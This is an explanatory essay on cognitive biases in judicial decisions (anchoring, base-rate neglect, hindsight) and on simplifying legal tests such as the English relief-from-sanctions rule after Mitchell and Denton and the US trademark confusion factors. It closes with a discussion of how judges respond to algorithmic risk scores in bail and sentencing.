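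These limits matter for an experiment described in Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge's brain with science*, in which judges fined a noisy nightclub called "Club 11,866" much more than an identical one called "Club 58". A number in a name is close to an incidental one, so this result needs replication before anyone relies on it. The sentencing experiments are more reliable because their participants had to judge whether the demand was too high or too low.

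Courts usually hear at least two numbers, one from each side. In *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors* (2025), people who saw a high and a low number gave answers in between, but the number they saw first had more influence. This order effect was no longer significant when the researchers added a distracting task after each number. The participants weren't judges, and a trial may include plenty of distraction between one side's demand and the other's.

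Englich points out another problem with relying on the defence to balance the prosecutor. In German trials the prosecutor recommends a sentence first, and in experiments, defence lawyers moved their own recommendations towards the prosecutor's, apparently without noticing. The judge may then hear two recommendations that are both too high.

### Leaving out a good cue or letting in a bad one

Judges in the barrel problem neglected the base rate, which was a valid cue. Anchoring in the dice experiment was the opposite error, because participants let an invalid cue, the number rolled, influence their judgments.

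A fast-and-frugal rule ignores most of the available information, so it risks the first error, but it can still use the base rate. With the inspectors' other two figures fixed, a judge could ask only whether workers are careless with more than 1 barrel in 91. If so, carelessness is the more likely cause, and if not, it isn't. This one-cue rule always gives the same answer as the full calculation. The judges who failed used the wrong cue, rather than too few cues.

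Relying on only a few facts can also protect against anchoring. Suppose a court sentences a shoplifter using the mapping model, the counting method described earlier, with a list of five facts. A dice roll can't change the result, because it isn't on the list and the judge never has to turn a general impression into a number of months. A judge who weighs "all the circumstances" lacks both protections, so the roll can affect the sentence.

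The protection depends on which facts the rule uses as cues. If one of the five facts is whether the theft was "serious", an irrelevant number could still influence the answer. In the last experiment in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high number than after a low one, so a judge might find more of the five facts proved after a high number. Facts such as the number of previous convictions leave less room for this influence. A rule that starts with the prosecutor's demand offers no protection from the influence of that demand.

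Neglecting a low base rate always makes the suspected cause look too likely. Anchoring produces noise when the numbers are random, but systematic bias when they are regularly too high or too low. For example, a $75,000 minimum is far below what any badly injured plaintiff should receive, so if it affects awards, it should repeatedly lower them for the people with the worst injuries.

### How much of this would happen in a courtroom

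Gigerenzer and others who study ecological rationality have a strong reply to the barrel problem. People usually learn how common things are by counting cases, not by reading percentages. In counts, which these researchers call natural frequencies, the problem looks like this:

- Of every 100,000 barrels, workers secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those fall.
- They secure the other 99,900 properly, and 999 of those fall.

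The counts make it fairly easy to see that most of the 1,089 fallen barrels had been secured properly. They already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to use it. Learning to convert probabilities into counts helped most of the gynaecologists in Gigerenzer's mammogram example. It would probably help many judges too, although the judges in the 2001 study didn't see the problem as counts. Jonathan Koehler, whom Guthrie and colleagues cite, argued in 1996 that researchers had exaggerated how much people neglect base rates.

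This reply undermines the claim that judges can't use base rates, but not the finding that many neglect them when they have to combine separate probabilities themselves. A judge who hears expert testimony given as separate probabilities faces the same problem as the judges in the experiment, unless someone in the courtroom does the conversion.

Rewording the problem doesn't help with anchoring, because no wording makes a dice roll informative. A better objection to the anchoring experiments is that short written cases (vignettes) leave out what normally guides a judge, such as precedents, comparable awards, argument from both sides and the need to give reasons. Without these, participants might rely on any number they see. But Englich's case files included expert opinions and witness statements, and participants called them realistic and complete. Even so, experienced judges who read the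 shoplifting file gave anything from an acquittal to 15 months. The uncertainty that lets an anchor influence a sentence therefore seems to come largely from sentencing itself, not just from thin materials.

Bystranowski and colleagues also compared short vignettes with written cases of more than 1,000 words. In studies that compared a number with no number, the average effect was 0.55 for the short cases and 0.43 for the long ones. In studies that compared high and low numbers, length made almost no difference. When the case included a competing number, the effect was smaller in the first kind of study but larger in the second, so the evidence on whether a competing number reduces the effect is mixed.

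Two experiments on hindsight show that procedure can make a difference. In the first, from the 2001 study, Guthrie and colleagues described a court order against a prisoner who kept filing hopeless claims, told each judge one of three results of the appeal, and asked which result had been most likely. Of the judges who learned that the appeal court had upheld the order, 82% said that result was the most likely, compared with 40% and 28% of those who learned of the other two results.

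The second experiment concerned a police officer who thought he smelled drugs near a parked car. Some judges decided whether to authorise a search. Others learned that the officer had already searched without permission and found drugs and a murder weapon, and decided whether the court could use this evidence. In the first group, 24% found sufficient grounds for the search, compared with 28% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gave no clear evidence that the discovery made the search look more justified in hindsight.

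Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed law on searches led judges to think through the rules instead of trusting their first impression. But the second experiment asked for a ruling, while the first asked only for a prediction, so the type of question may explain the difference. Either way, when a vignette resembled their normal work and had clear rules, judges resisted an error that affected them elsewhere.

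Damages and sentences often lack such rules, so the influence of irrelevant numbers is the finding most likely to carry over to real courts. The size of that influence in actual cases is much less certain. Court files show that German judges give sentences close to what prosecutors demand, but a real demand reflects the facts of the case, so much of that agreement may be reasonable.

*Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) offers better evidence from real cases. Srinivasan used felony sentences in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, to examine how judges' sentencing changed after they sentenced someone for first-degree murder. Their sentences for other defendants became 13% longer. The increase was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and in the severity of the charge, and the extra punishment that Black defendants received temporarily rose by 91% as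 a result.

The murder had nothing to do with these later defendants, so an irrelevant cue affected real sentences, and its effects were worse for an identifiable group. This may not be anchoring in the narrow sense, because a murder trial leaves a judge thinking of both a very long sentence and a killing, and either could make the next sentence harsher.

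## Writing legal tests that judges can apply

In Guthrie and colleagues' experiments, judges resisted hindsight bias when they ruled on a police search, an area with detailed rules, but not when they predicted the result of an appeal. If the rules explain the difference, better drafting might help judges with other decisions too. Levy suggests several ways to redesign a long list of factors. The table applies them to the old rule 3.9, on relief from sanctions.

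| Change | Example for rule 3.9 | Error it reduces | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer factors | Keep only promptness, explanation and past compliance | Different judges overlook different factors | Every judge gets the same unusual cases wrong |
| Grouped factors | Treat intention, explanation and fault as one factor, the reason for the breach | Judges count overlapping facts twice | A serious fact gets lost in a mild group |
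| Ordered steps | Ask first whether the breach disrupted the case | Minor facts outweigh a decisive one | An early answer ends the search too soon |
| Stated weights | Count past compliance double | Judges give the same fact different weights | Every judge uses the same wrong weight |
| Scoring aid | Score each factor and add up the scores | Judges combine the facts inconsistently | A precise total hides vague scores |

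Most of these changes reduce noise but can create systematic bias. When judges decide for themselves how much weight to give past breaches, some may give too much and others too little, so their errors fall on different people. If a rule sets the wrong weight, every court makes the same error about the same kind of litigant. Because the weight is written down, though, a drafting committee can find the mistake and correct it.

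The case for grouping the factors comes from research on short-term memory. Levy cites George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind, and later work that puts the limit at three or four groups of items. However, a judge can read the factors on the page and doesn't have to memorise them. The hard part is weighing them against each other, which a judge with six groups still has to do.

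### Nine scores and a pass mark

Levy's most detailed proposal is a scoring aid. The judge would rate each of the nine factors from 0 to 10, for example, 0 for an intentional breach and 10 for a prompt application. A total above 45.9, which is 51% of the 90 available points, would suggest granting relief. The judge could depart from that result by giving reasons.

The aid gives the answer that Levy considers right in the experiment's Omega case. Suppose a judge gives 5 to each of the three factors with no information and the two that could favour either side, and 0 for Omega's last-minute application and its six broken orders. Even with full marks on the other two factors, the total would be only 45.

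Suppose a company deliberately ignores an order, has no excuse, and has broken earlier orders. It applies promptly for relief, the trial date is safe, and the breach has done little harm. The judge gives 0 each for intention, explanation, fault and past compliance. Promptness, the trial date and the two factors about effects on the parties get 10 each, and the administration of justice gets 6.

| How the judge adds the scores | Total | Relief requires more than | Result |
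|---|---|---|---|
| All nine factors equally | 46 of 90 | 45.9 | Relief |
| Related factors averaged into one score | 36 of 60 | 30.6 | Relief |
| Past compliance counted twice | 46 of 100 | 51 | Refusal |

The same scores lead to relief or refusal depending on the weights. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because three of the nine factors concern the reason for the breach and only one concerns past compliance. If the judge gave 5 instead of 6 for the administration of justice, the vaguest factor on the list, the first total would fall to 45 and the company would lose. A judge who already wanted to grant relief could easily give the 6.

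Dawes's results support equal weights for predicting an outcome, such as a student's grades. Applications for relief have no such outcome to predict, so data can't show that equal weights are accurate. Levy also suggests taking the weights from judges' past decisions. That would make judges more consistent but would also preserve the leniency that the 2013 reformers wanted to end.

The pass mark has a similar problem. Levy bases it on the balance of probabilities, the standard of proof in civil cases. But that standard concerns how likely a disputed fact is to be true, and a total of 46 doesn't mean there is a 51% chance that granting relief is right. Setting the pass mark is a policy choice about how forgiving courts should be.

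### From nine factors to two

In April 2013 a new rule replaced the nine factors with two: the need for litigation to be efficient and proportionate in cost, and the need to enforce rules and orders. The judge still had to consider "all the circumstances". According to 33 Bedford Row's *Mitchell v News Group Newspapers*, a barristers' note on the first appeal under the new rule, the change was meant to signal a shift in balance, spare judges from reciting all nine factors, and simplify the rule.

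In *Mitchell*, which the Court of Appeal decided that November, the claimant had filed his costs budget six days late. The court had to arrange another hearing and gave up half a day that it had set aside for asbestosis claims. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal of relief and called the two factors "of paramount importance". It also gave guidance that some judges turned into a two-question rule:

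1. Was the breach trivial? If so, grant relief, provided the party applied promptly.
2. If not, was there a good reason for it? If so, grant relief. If not, refuse.

This is a fast-and-frugal tree. Levy welcomed the decision in *Mitchell* because giving priority to enforcement avoided the old weighing of many factors. But lawyers kept fighting over it. Holland, in *Denton v White*, counts at least five Court of Appeal decisions that featured *Mitchell* in less than seven months, and reports a great deal of litigation in the lower courts.

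The Court of Appeal then reconsidered its guidance in *Denton v TH White Limited* (2014), where it heard three appeals together and allowed all of them.

| Case | Breach | Lower court | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton | Six new witness statements about a month before a ten-day trial | Granted relief and postponed the trial | Refused relief |
| Decadent | A cheque for court fees, sent to arrive a day late, went missing | Refused relief, which ended the claim | Granted relief |
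| Utilise | A costs budget arrived 45 minutes late | Refused relief | Granted relief |

The two-question rule failed in different ways in *Decadent* and *Utilise*. In *Decadent*, the judge found that the breach was not trivial and that there was no good reason for it, so the rule led the judge to refuse relief. But neither question covered the consequences, and the company lost its whole claim because it paid £1,200 in fees three weeks late.

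Judges following the same guidance disagreed about whether almost identical delays were "trivial". In *Utilise*, the lower courts accepted that a 45-minute delay might be trivial by itself, but not for a party that had also been 13 days late in reporting on settlement talks. In another case that year, a judge had called a 46-minute delay trivial and held that earlier breaches couldn't change that.

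The Court of Appeal replaced the two questions with three stages. A judge first assesses how serious or significant the breach was, then asks why it happened, and finally considers all the circumstances. Relief is likely if the breach was minor or had a good reason. Otherwise the decision usually depends on the third stage, where past breaches and promptness count. *Denton v White*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, describes this as the test courts must apply.

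### Why the shorter rule was not simpler

The amendment removed words but kept the instruction to consider "all the circumstances", which had made the old rule open-ended. Judges can still consider promptness, past breaches and everything else under that phrase, so a judge dealing with a serious breach and no good excuse still faces roughly the old list. The legal scholar Andrew Higgins, whom Levy quotes, called the new rule "virtually content free".

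The two remaining factors are also aims rather than facts. A judge can find out whether a party applied promptly, but "the need to enforce compliance" is present in every case and doesn't show how much enforcement a particular breach deserves. The legal scholar Richard Epstein gives a similar example from employment law. A rule that employers may dismiss workers only for "just cause" is very short, but the list of what might count as just cause is almost endless.

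Even the judges in *Denton* disagreed about the weight of the two factors. The majority held that judges should give them "particular weight", partly because the rule committee had rejected a draft that listed "the interests of justice in the particular case" instead of enforcement. Lord Justice Jackson, who had written that draft, thought the rule only required judges to consider the factors. He agreed with the majority on all three results, but warned that the disagreement might matter in less clear-cut cases.

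Asking only whether the breach itself seriously disrupted the litigation would have been enough to predict the Court of Appeal's three decisions. It did in *Denton* but not in the other two cases. The majority considered that disruption when assessing seriousness and again when applying the efficiency factor, so the stages overlap. Three extreme cases can't show that the question would work in general, but it is closer to a usable rule than the text of rule 3.9.

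The three stages still improve on an unordered list, because a judge can deal quickly with minor breaches and save the full weighing for serious ones. But hard cases remain unpredictable.

### Cutting the trademark test

Reformers have proposed more drastic cuts to the American trademark tests. *Trademark Confusion Simplified* (Lim, 2022) recommends three core factors and two "safe harbors" that protect certain uses of a mark, with AI tools to help courts apply them. Reichert would centre the test on the similarity of the marks and the relatedness of the goods, and use the other factors only as tiebreakers in ambiguous cases.

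Reichert's two-factor rule disagreed with the trademark board in only 23 comparisons. In 19 of them, both factors favoured confusion, but the board found none because the mark was weak or many businesses used similar ones. For example, the board judged BOX a weak name for cloud storage and ASK a weak one for question-and-answer software. In the other four, the board found confusion although one factor was against it, for reasons that included the fame of the older mark.

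The rule therefore tends to favour owners of weak marks and can fail owners of famous ones. A tiebreaker wouldn't correct the first error, because there is no tie when both main factors clearly favour confusion. It would be better to add a third question that lets a party prove a mark is exceptionally weak or famous. Lim argues that a mark's strength does not solve the test's problems, but strength seems to have decided most of these exceptions.

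The exceptions also show that a factor that rarely matters can still decide a few cases, so an average can be a poor guide to which factors to drop. Across Reichert's whole dataset, fame had no statistically significant effect once the model included the two main factors (p = 0.06). Yet an appeal court set aside a board's ruling that allowed FIDO LAY for pet treats, because the board had given too little weight to the fame of FRITO-LAY.

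Bone (2012), in *Taking the Confusion Out of “Likelihood of Confusion”*, makes a more basic objection to the test. The modern list of factors emerged in 1961 and 1962 as a compromise between judges who disagreed about how far trademark protection should reach. It drew on both sides without settling the disagreement. Bone argues that confusion shouldn't be enough for liability when it does little harm and nobody has behaved wrongly. He argues that courts should ask about harm and treat deliberate deception as a wrong in itself.

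If Bone is right, a two-factor test could predict confusion perfectly and still give the wrong legal answer. Bone's approach would also clarify the role of intent. Bad faith would matter in itself, so judges wouldn't have to treat it as doubtful evidence of what shoppers think.

### What the law loses when judges ignore factors

Courts have a duty to consider relevant evidence, but a short rule can require them to ignore some of it. In 2019 an American appeal court set aside a trademark board's ruling because the board hadn't discussed evidence that Guild Mortgage and another business had coexisted for over 40 years without known confusion. That evidence bears directly on whether customers are likely to be confused, but a strict two-factor rule would exclude it.

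Epstein's answer is to compare simple rules with what complex ones achieve in practice. If judges can't combine nine factors, a longer list won't ensure that each one gets proper consideration. This is a good reply where judges do overlook factors, but the trademark data don't prove that they do, since minor factors may affect the findings on the main ones. Epstein also treats simplicity only as a presumption that a good enough reason can overcome, and forty years of peaceful coexistence looks like such a reason.

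People also expect a court to judge their own case, not the category it falls into. The company in *Decadent* had a strong complaint of this kind. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has defended rules against this objection by arguing that a rule has to apply even in some cases where it gives a worse result, because it no longer constrains judges if they can set it aside whenever they dislike the outcome.

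Discretion doesn't guarantee individual justice either. Lim cites two judges in the same Miami courthouse who heard similar asylum cases. One granted asylum in 88% of them and the other in 5%. For many applicants, the judge must have mattered more than the details of their case. A fixed rule would remove that disparity, but if it were wrong about one kind of refugee, it would be wrong about every refugee of that kind, and a high overall accuracy rate wouldn't justify the error to them.

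Another objection is that a judge who stops at the first factor may leave no record of the rest, which gives the losing party less to challenge on appeal. But broad tests can also make appeals harder to win. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Mitchell* because it fell within the judge's discretion, though Jackson later called the decision "very tough". A finding that a breach delayed the trial is easier to check than a conclusion that the circumstances as a whole favoured refusal. And if judges make their findings on minor factors fit the result they reached on the main ones, the written reasons may not be the ones that decided the case.

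The objection that parties will exploit a simple rule is well supported. After *Mitchell*, lawyers refused reasonable extensions and opposed applications for relief, hoping that an opponent's small mistake would win them the case. The Court of Appeal responded by threatening heavy costs orders against parties who did this.

But parties exploit vague tests too. Reichert describes large companies that pressure small ones into giving up their trademarks, knowing that the small companies can't afford to go to court to find out how a judge would weigh thirteen factors. A consumer survey alone can cost $30,000 to $150,000. A clearer rule would help small companies predict whether they would win. Drafters can also base rules on facts that are hard to manipulate, such as whether the court had to move the trial date.

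The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that whether a rule is worth writing depends on how often it will be applied. A rule sets out in advance what the law requires, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, while a standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", leaves the court to decide afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply. If a detailed rule on late documents cost an extra £1 million to develop and saved £500 per application, it would pay for itself after 2,000 applications. A rule is therefore worth developing for common breaches, but rare ones are better left to a standard.

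Schauer has also argued that rules and standards tend to converge, because judges add exceptions to rules and develop fixed tests for standards. In little more than a year, *Mitchell* turned Rule 3.9 from an open standard into something like a rule, and *Denton* made it more flexible again.

More detailed, precise rules may not make judges' decisions more predictable. Fred Ellinghaus and Ted Wright gave students contract disputes to decide, using either a broad principle or a detailed rule. The detailed rules didn't produce more agreement, and in easier cases the broad principles produced more. Levy takes this as support for simplicity, since the detailed rules were also more complicated.

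### What judges do with a risk score

Many American criminal courts already use something close to Levy's scoring aid, giving judges a risk score and a recommendation but leaving the decision to them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other aims. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

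In an earlier version of the study, presented by Doleac (2019), scoring just above the "low-risk" cut-off raised an offender's chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. People just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump at that point is good evidence that judges were reacting to the label. But they often rejected the advice. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, judges in the Virginia study overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion (an alternative to prison) and 27% of recommendations against it.

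*Triage Score* describes a cleaner test, a randomized trial in Utah in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment for some defendants and not for others. The judges made the first bail decision from written documents alone, without a hearing. We calculated the percentages below from the trial's figures. "Released" means that the judge didn't require cash bail.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
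|---|---|---|
| Released when the tool recommended it | 20% | 28% |
| Released when the tool recommended against it | 15% | 16% |
| New arrest or citation within two years, all defendants | 16% | 17% |

The score made judges more lenient towards people for whom it recommended leniency, but judges still required cash bail for 72% of these people. The difference in new arrests is small enough to be due to chance. There was no hearing, so judges can't have based these overrides on a defendant's manner or a lawyer's argument. They did have the arresting officer's account of the offence, which the score leaves out.

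We can't tell from these figures whether the overrides were mistakes. *Triage Score* points out that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change it. Some people would stay out of trouble either way, some would offend either way, and cash bail might make others more likely to offend. The useful fact for a judge is how much the decision would change a defendant's behavior, which can vary greatly between two people with the same risk score.

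How much a score appears to help also depends on the judges in the trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses a similar experiment from Dane County, Wisconsin, to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and examines how a trial's design affects its results. A judge who sees scores in half of the cases may learn from them and decide the other half differently, in which case the comparison would understate the score's effect.

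In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They also find limited evidence on when overriding the scores improves decisions. The study by Angelova and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that many overrides make decisions less accurate.

Uneven use of a score can also create disparities that aren't in the score. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient bail recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others.

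This can happen even when no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. In a made-up example, two judges each see 100 low-risk defendants and release half of them. The first judge's defendants are 80 white and 20 Black, and the second's are 20 white and 80 Black. The court then starts recommending release for all of them. The first judge's release rate rises to 90%, while the second judge ignores the advice and still releases 50%. Across both judges, the release rate rises from 50% to 82% for white defendants but only to 58% for Black defendants. A court that introduces a scoring aid therefore needs to record which judges override it and for which defendants.

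Requiring judges to follow the score would remove that problem but make any error in the score much harder to correct. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers at the US immigration agency ICE almost never overrode their risk tool when it recommended detention, perhaps because they lacked judges' independence. Whoever sets the tool's cut-off then effectively decides who stays in detention, and the agency can change its policy without announcing it by moving the cut-off.
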